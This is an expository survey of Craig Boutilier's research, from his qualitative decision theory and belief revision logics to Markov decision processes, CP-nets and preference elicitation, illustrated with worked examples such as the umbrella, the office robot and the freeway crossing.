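An agent that considers only its preferences can choose the wrong action. On a cloudy day, the best outcome may be to stay dry without carrying an umbrella, but an agent that expects rain should take one. Boutilier's logic QDT therefore orders the same worlds in two ways, by preference and by normality. The preference ordering determines which statements I(B | A) are true, and the normality ordering determines which default rules A ⇒ B are true. The logic puts no other constraint on how the two orderings relate.

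QDT also needs some account of what the agent can do. Boutilier divides the basic statements into those the agent controls and those it does not. The agent can make each controllable statement true or false without affecting any other basic statement. Given the known facts KB, it then finds its goals and actions in four steps:

1. Add the default conclusions, which are all the factual statements true in the most normal worlds where KB is true.
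2. Keep only the conclusions whose truth the agent cannot influence. Call this set UI(KB).
3. Find the most preferred worlds where UI(KB) is true. The agent's goals are the controllable propositions that are true in all of them.
4. Choose a set of actions that guarantees one of these worlds.

In one of Boutilier's examples, a robot prepares an office before its user arrives. The user prefers tea and a high thermostat setting when it rains, and coffee and a low setting otherwise. The drink matters more to the user than the temperature. The robot knows that the sky is overcast, the thermostat is low and there is no coffee or tea. It also has a default rule that overcast skies normally bring rain.

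In step 1 the robot concludes that it will rain. In step 2 it keeps "overcast" and "rain" and sets aside the facts about the thermostat and the drinks, which it can change. The best worlds that remain have tea and a high thermostat setting, so it makes tea and turns up the heat. It could also bring coffee, since the user has not said they want only one drink, but that would be an unnecessary action.

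The robot should discard the facts it can change, but only after step 1. If it kept the fact that the thermostat is low, it would conclude that the thermostat should stay low, because "ideally A given A" is a theorem. But if it discarded that fact before step 1, it could lose evidence about things it cannot change. For example, if the user turns the thermostat up in the evening when they expect rain the next day, a high setting is a sign of rain, even though turning it up does not cause rain.

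Step 4 is needed because goals are only necessary conditions for reaching a best world. If helping someone is a goal, then logic makes "help them or kill them" a goal too, and killing them would achieve it. Boutilier therefore looks for actions that are sufficient. A set of actions G is sufficient if it is consistent with UI(KB) and

all (UI(KB) ⊃ ■(UI(KB) ⊃ ¬G))

Here ■ refers to less preferred worlds. The formula means that if UI(KB) is true at two worlds and one is worse, the agent does not carry out G in the worse one. Carrying out G therefore always leads to one of the best worlds consistent with UI(KB).

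The division into controllable and uncontrollable statements is a simplification. An agent may have to plan how to arrange a lift to work before it knows whether it can, but it needs a goal before it can plan. Boutilier lets the agent start from a rough judgement of its abilities. If the planner finds that a goal is not feasible, the agent derives a new one.

### Taking or leaving the umbrella

These goals are reasonable when the agent knows, or expects by default, everything relevant that it cannot control. Now suppose it has no idea whether it will rain. Boutilier ranks the possible outcomes as follows:

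| Action | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | second best | third best |
| Leave the umbrella | worst | best |

An optimistic agent compares the best possible outcome of each action (maximax) and leaves the umbrella at home, while a cautious agent compares the worst possible outcomes (maximin) and takes it. Both rules need only an ordering of outcomes, unlike rules that average utilities or measure regret. Boutilier proved that the goals from step 3 are the same as the optimistic agent's, so the basic procedure is risky whenever something important is unknown.

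Optimism makes sense if a cooperative partner decides the unknown facts, and caution makes sense if an opponent does, but neither of them decides the weather. Boutilier suggests that when several actions have equally good worst outcomes, even a cautious agent should choose among them by their better outcomes. Caution can also take more computation, because a cautious agent may have to compare every combination of actions, while an optimistic agent can decide each statement it controls separately with a simple test.

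Suppose it never rains from a clear sky and the agent can look outside before leaving. If the sky is clear, the cautious agent leaves its umbrella at home, and if it is cloudy, it takes the umbrella as planned. Boutilier counts an observation as worthwhile if at least one result would change the agent's choice. This is a non-numerical version of decision theory's "value of information". Good news can change a cautious agent's choice, and bad news, such as a forecast of rain, can change an optimistic agent's choice. Sometimes two observations are worthwhile only together. If an action is safe only when two conditions hold, a cautious agent that can check just one of them will avoid the action whatever it finds.

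### Running across the freeway

Caution does not protect the agent from outcomes that its defaults exclude. In Boutilier's example, someone can run across a freeway or use a crosswalk, which takes five minutes longer. The agent concludes by default that a person who runs across reaches the other side safely, so it compares the arrival times and runs. Boutilier had already pointed out the problem in his 1993 paper.

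He still defended the separation of belief from choice. It is simple, it does not require likelihood and desirability to share a scale, and people often have the stakes in mind when they state a default. He also worked out when it is safe. Suppose the tiers of the preference ordering do have utilities, even if nobody has stated them, and let

- ε be an upper bound on the probability that the default conclusions are false,
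- δ be the smallest difference in utility between neighbouring tiers,
- Δ be the difference in utility between the top and bottom tiers.

If the defaults are true, the actions QDT recommends lead to an outcome at least δ better than any other actions would. If the defaults are false, the recommended actions may do worse, but by no more than Δ. No other actions can therefore have a higher expected utility as long as

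δ(1 − ε) ≥ εΔ

This is the same as requiring that ε be at most δ/(δ + Δ). Whether or not the condition holds, following QDT loses at most εΔ in expected utility compared with the best choice.

The office robot's preference ordering has four tiers. Suppose their utilities are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that the default about rain fails one time in ten. Then δ is 1 and Δ is 3, so the two sides of the condition are 0.9 and 0.3, and it holds. It would still hold if the default failed one time in four.

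In the freeway example, suppose that arriving early has utility 1, taking the crosswalk and arriving five minutes later has utility 0, and being hit has utility −10,000. If one runner in a thousand is hit, the condition compares 0.999 with 10.001 and fails. Running has an expected utility of 0.999 − 10, or about −9, so the agent should use the crosswalk, whose utility is 0.

If being hit had utility −100 instead, the expected utility of running would be about 0.9, and running would be the better choice. The preference and normality orderings are the same in both versions, so no method that uses only these orderings can choose correctly in both.

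The condition can also fail when the recommended choice is good, because Δ includes outcomes unrelated to the decision. If the robot's ordering also contained an office fire with utility −10,000, its decision to make tea would fail the test, although making tea instead of coffee has no effect on the risk of fire. Checking the condition also requires at least rough estimates of the numbers that QDT was meant to do without.

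### Weighing likelihood against desirability

Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, keeps the trade-off between likelihood and desirability by using orders of magnitude. Each world has a degree of surprise, as in Spohn's ranking functions, and an integer for its desirability. One degree of surprise cancels one degree of desirability. To evaluate an action, Pearl takes the largest value of desirability minus surprise among its good outcomes, or 0 if none is positive. He does the same for its bad outcomes, using how bad they are instead of how desirable, and subtracts the second result from the first. If the two results are equal and above 0, he calls the action's value "ambiguous".

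In the freeway example, this method can rank using the crosswalk above running across. Suppose being hit has desirability −3 and surprise 2, while saving five minutes has desirability 0. Running then scores −1 and the crosswalk scores 0. If being hit had surprise 4 instead, it would be too unlikely to matter.

Boutilier objected that Pearl's method requires more information and is no longer truly qualitative, since the user has to put surprise and desirability on matching scales. Bonet and Geffner (1996) made a similar criticism in *Arguing for Decisions*. They also found that if the only thing at stake is a goal with desirability 1, an action that makes success likely gets the same score as one that makes success and failure equally plausible.

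Pearl in turn questioned whether Boutilier's logic could easily represent cause and effect. Boutilier found an example of this problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. An agent that assumes the other player reasons as it does might adopt the defaults "if I cooperate, so will the other" and "if I do not, neither will the other". Boutilier noted that these defaults would have to apply after the agent's choice, whereas QDT draws its default conclusions before the agent acts and then holds fixed whatever the agent cannot influence.

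In a later paper, *Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994), Tan and Pearl allowed surprising worlds to count if they are extremely desirable or undesirable, as the freeway example requires. They also let more specific desires override general ones. Their system attaches numerical degrees to desires. Boutilier suggested that an agent could learn some trade-offs from commands. If a user tells a robot fetching coffee to run across the street to save three minutes, the robot can infer that running is also worth the risk when a courier deadline is at stake.

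Bonet and Geffner tried to avoid a common scale. Their model ranks goals by importance, classes possibilities as likely, plausible or unlikely, and lets a more important goal outweigh all lesser ones unless success is unlikely. They give the counterexample of a patient with a fatal disease whose only treatment has unpleasant side effects and probably will not work. Death is likely with or without the treatment, so the model treats the two options as equal on survival and recommends doing nothing, to avoid the side effects. It gives no weight to the small chance of a cure, just as QDT gives none to the unlikely disaster on the freeway. The model can detect when a small change in one judgement, such as from "unlikely" to "plausible", would change which important goals are at stake. Bonet and Geffner suggest reconsidering the decision in such cases, which the model cannot resolve.

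## From the early logics to probabilistic planning and preference elicitation

Boutilier had begun to work with numerical probabilities and utilities by 1994, the year he published QDT. In *Research Interests*, an undated statement on his university website, he writes that he did much of his work on default reasoning and belief revision "with an eye toward" qualitative theories of decision making. He also calls that work part of his "past life". He does not explain there how the early logics led to his later methods, but his papers and their citations show some of the steps.

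### Beliefs about a changing world

The AGM postulates suit a world that stays the same while the agent corrects its mistakes. If the world has changed, the agent needs a different operation, which Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon called update. In their 1991 model, the agent works out how each world it considers possible would most plausibly have changed to make the new information true. Each world therefore needs its own ordering of possible changes.

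In *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* (1994), Boutilier derived these orderings from events. The agent finds the most plausible event that would explain an observation, then predicts what else that event would have changed. Suppose a company knows that Fred earns $40,000 and works in either Purchasing or Finance, then learns that he now earns $50,000. The more plausible explanation is a raise without a promotion if he works in Purchasing, and a promotion if he works in Finance. The company should therefore conclude that Fred has moved up a level if he works in Finance, but not if he works in Purchasing.

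Boutilier objected to the assumption in Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates that some change could explain any consistent observation, whichever possible world was the actual one. If a company doesn't know whether Fred works in Finance or Purchasing, but Finance caps salaries at $80,000 and he now earns $90,000, the company can sensibly conclude that he works in Purchasing. The observation then fills a gap in the company's earlier beliefs as well as reporting a change.

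*Generalized Update* (1995) combines revision and update. Boutilier used Spohn's ranks here instead of a plain ordering, because an agent can add ranks together. If event e turns world w into world v, the rank of the whole change is

κ(w) + κ(e, given w) + κ(v, given w and e)

Of the changes that fit what it observes, the agent accepts those with the lowest total rank. In one example, a woman believes she left her book on the patio (rank 0), but she may have left it inside (rank 1). Rain has rank 1 and the sprinkler has rank 2. Both wet the grass, but only rain reaches the patio.

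| Where the book was | Event | Book afterwards | Total rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patio | Rain | Wet | 1 |
| Patio | Sprinkler | Dry | 2 |
| Inside | Rain | Dry | 2 |
| Inside | Sprinkler | Dry | 3 |

If she sees only that the grass is wet, she concludes that it rained and that her book is wet. If she also learns that the book is dry, two explanations are equally plausible, and she no longer knows where she left it. If the sprinkler had been less plausible, with rank 3, she would have concluded that the book was inside all along.

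AGM revision is the special case in which no event can change anything. Boutilier also pointed out that the formula is the qualitative counterpart of multiplying the probabilities of the starting state, the event and the outcome.

In the same year, Boutilier applied revision to probabilities. *On the Revision of Probabilistic Belief States* (1995) represents beliefs by Popper functions, which give conditional probabilities even when the condition has probability zero. An agent can therefore learn something it had given no chance. Boutilier described two ways to revise a Popper function, one based on Spohn's ranks, and showed that neither has a natural interpretation as conditioning an ordinary probability function on the new information.

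### Observations that may be wrong

Friedman and Halpern had criticized theories of revision for not specifying how far an agent can trust its observations. Boutilier then worked with them on *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (1998), which presents a model that does. The model drops the AGM postulate that an agent always believes what it has just learned, and it distinguishes observing A from A being true.

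Each possible observation has a rank in each world, which measures how surprising the observation would be if that world were the actual one. The model is simplest under the Markov assumption, which here means this rank depends only on the world, not on earlier observations. After observing A, for each world, the agent adds the rank of observing A there to the world's old rank, then subtracts the same number from every total so that the lowest is 0 again.

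The paper's example is a market researcher who knows that people exaggerate their salaries. The researcher gives rank 0 to a report that is $20,000 too high, rank 1 to one that is $10,000 too high, rank 2 to an honest report and rank 3 to anything else. Suppose the researcher starts with three equally plausible salaries and excludes all others:

| Actual salary | Start | After a report of $60,000 | After a second report, of $70,000 |
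|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| $40,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $50,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The researcher first believes that the salary is $40,000 and then that it is $50,000, but never believes any of the reports. The order of the reports can affect the final beliefs under natural revision, but not under the Markov assumption.

Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern also worked out when an agent should believe what it observes. If observing A is always less surprising in worlds where A is true than in worlds where it is false, observing A enough times will convince the agent of A, provided A is compatible with what it has observed before. If false observations are impossible, the agent believes A at once, as the AGM postulate requires.

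In this model the world does not change. *A Unified Model of Qualitative Belief Change* (1998), which Boutilier wrote alone, extends generalized update to repeated changes and noisy observations. He described the result as analogous to Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising probabilities based on evidence.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a numerical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and rewards measure how well the agent is doing. If the state is hidden, the agent sees only observations that are more likely in some states than in others, and it keeps a probability for each state. Boutilier's qualitative models have most of the same parts:

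| Qualitative belief change | Markov decision process with hidden states |
|---|---|
| Rank of a world | Probability of a state |
| Ranks of events and their outcomes | Probabilities of the next state |
| Rank of an observation in a world | Probability of an observation in a state |
| Add the ranks along each path and take the lowest total | Multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results |
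| No counterpart | Rewards |

Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern document part of the parallel by comparing their treatment of observations with the models used in control theory and citing Karl Åström's 1965 paper on Markov decision processes with incomplete state information. But the qualitative models cover only what the agent believes, not how it should choose.

Boutilier's work on planning began several years before the 1998 models, so they cannot have been its origin. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (1999), a survey he wrote with Thomas Dean and Steve Hanks, cites papers on Markov decision processes that he co-wrote in 1994 and 1995. One of his 1995 co-authors was Moisés Goldszmidt, with whom he had studied revision by conditionals. The event-based paper of 1994 cites planning research by Dean and by Hanks. His work on revision and his work on planning overlapped in time and involved some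 of the same people.

The survey's main example is again an office robot. It fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory, but one in ten of its attempts to move fails, and its sensors sometimes miss the mail. Probabilities replace QDT's default rules, and utilities replace its preference ordering. The robot has a policy instead of a goal. A policy specifies an action for every situation, and the best policy has the highest expected utility. Unlikely disasters now count in proportion to their probability and severity, as the freeway example requires.

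The robot's world has six features, which allow 400 states, so a full table of transition probabilities for a single action would have 160,000 entries. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks avoid such tables by describing states through their features, as logical planning programs do. Getting coffee, for instance, affects only whether the robot has coffee, and an algorithm can use this fact without going through the states one by one. Boutilier's logics had similarly described a whole ordering of worlds with a few formulas, though this comparison is the report's own.

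### CP-nets and the order of four meals

Probabilities replaced default rules in Boutilier's planning work, but he continued to study preferences without numbers. Boutilier, Brafman, Hoos and Poole introduced conditional preference networks (CP-nets) in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (1999). For each feature of an outcome, the user names its parents, the other features that affect their preference about it. The user then ranks the feature's values for every combination of the parents' values. Each ranking is a ceteris paribus preference, so it holds for any fixed values of the remaining features.

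Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, white wine with fish and red wine with meat. Here the main course is the parent of the wine. The order of the four meals follows from three comparisons, each of which changes one feature:

1. Fish with white wine is better than fish with red, because the diner prefers white wine with fish.
2. Fish with red wine is better than meat with red, because the diner prefers fish to meat when the wine is the same.
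3. Meat with red wine is better than meat with white, because the diner prefers red wine with meat.

The diner never said whether the main course matters more than the wine, but the diner's statements imply that it does. If the restaurant runs out of white wine, the diner should have fish with red. Boutilier and colleagues found it surprising that such weak statements could determine this. In a chain of three features, however, the statements do not determine whether violating the top preference is worse than violating both of those below it.

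Now read the same three statements as conditionals from Boutilier's 1994 logic: ideally fish, ideally white wine given fish, and ideally red wine given meat. They are all true in this order, from best to worst:

1. Fish with white wine
2. Meat with red wine
3. Fish with red wine
4. Meat with white wine

The best meal overall includes fish, the best fish meal has white wine, and the best meat meal has red. None of the conditionals compares fish with meat when the wine is red. An order that satisfies them can rank fish with red wine last, and a diner with that order would switch to meat if the white wine ran out. System Z ranks fish with red wine and meat with red wine equally.

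The 1994 reading suits a diner who means "fish, if I can have it with the right wine". This diner can add "ideally meat given red wine" as an exception without withdrawing the general preference for fish. In a CP-net, the choices of main course and wine would have to depend on each other. Boutilier and colleagues allow such circular networks but mostly set them aside. The network here would leave two meals at the top, fish with white wine and meat with red, and would no longer show that the diner prefers the first.

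CP-nets also require the kind of advance listing that Boutilier had objected to in ceteris paribus goals, because a user has to identify all the parents of a feature before ranking its values. The longer version of the paper, *CP-nets* (2004), relaxes this requirement by allowing incomplete tables. But CP-nets are compact and often easy to compute with. If 20 yes-or-no features have at most two parents each, 80 rankings are enough to describe preferences over more than a million outcomes. A program can find the best outcome by setting the parents first and then choosing the best value for each feature that depends on them. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes is harder, because the program has to find a series of single changes that leads from one to the other and improves the outcome at every step.

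The citations give only weak evidence that CP-nets grew out of QDT. The 1999 paper cites Doyle and Wellman's work on ceteris paribus goals and a 1997 paper on preference elicitation that Boutilier wrote with Brafman, Christopher Geib and Poole, but it does not cite QDT. The 2004 version mentions QDT once, in a list of related qualitative models. The motives are clearly similar, since both projects start by observing that ordinary users cannot be expected to supply detailed utilities. Boutilier and colleagues also note that a CP-net could represent how likely different states of the world are, so one structure could again represent both belief and preference. But they restrict their methods to choices without uncertainty.

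### Choosing which questions to ask

The 1999 paper ends with a problem that became central to Boutilier's later research. A program can find a good outcome more easily if it asks the user precise questions, but too many questions will annoy the user. In *Research Interests* he describes the task as weighing the burden of learning someone's preferences against the benefit for the decision at hand. His 1994 objection that calibrating utilities takes too many questions applies only if the program has to know every utility.

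From about 2002, Boutilier treated choosing which questions to ask a user as a decision problem. In the Bayesian version, the program assigns probabilities to the utilities the user might have. Suppose it has to order dinner for a guest. It assigns a 70% chance that the guest values fish at 10 and meat at 0, and a 30% chance that the guest values fish at 4 and meat at 8. If the program orders without asking, its best choice is fish, which has an expected utility of 8.2. If it first asks a question that reveals which kind of guest this is, the expected utility rises to 9.4. The question is worth asking if answering it reduces the guest's utility by less than 1.2.

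When the program can ask several questions, the problem can be modeled as a Markov decision process in which the user's utilities are the hidden state. The questions are actions, and the answers are observations that may be unreliable. As in QDT, a question matters only if its answer could change the choice, but the program can now also measure how much that change is worth.

A second approach, which Boutilier used in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, needs no probabilities, only a range for each utility. An option's maximum regret is the most the user could lose by getting it instead of the best alternative, and the program chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret.

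Suppose the guest's utility for fish is between 4 and 10, and for meat between 5 and 7. If the program orders fish, the guest could lose at most 3, when fish is worth 4 and meat 7. If it orders meat, the guest could lose at most 5, when meat is worth 5 and fish 10. The program therefore orders fish, although a cautious agent that looked only at the worst outcomes would order meat. The program can also ask the guest whether fish is worth at least 7. If the guest says yes, fish is certain to be at least as good as meat. If the guest says no, the program switches to meat, with a maximum regret of 2. It can stop asking once the possible loss is small enough, even without knowing the exact utilities. This rule needs only rough bounds on the utilities, but an ordering alone does not provide them.

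Boutilier joined Google in 2015, where he works on recommender systems among other topics. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, one of his papers from October 2025, addresses the same problem of what to ask users who have not fully stated what they want, this time in conversations with a language model.
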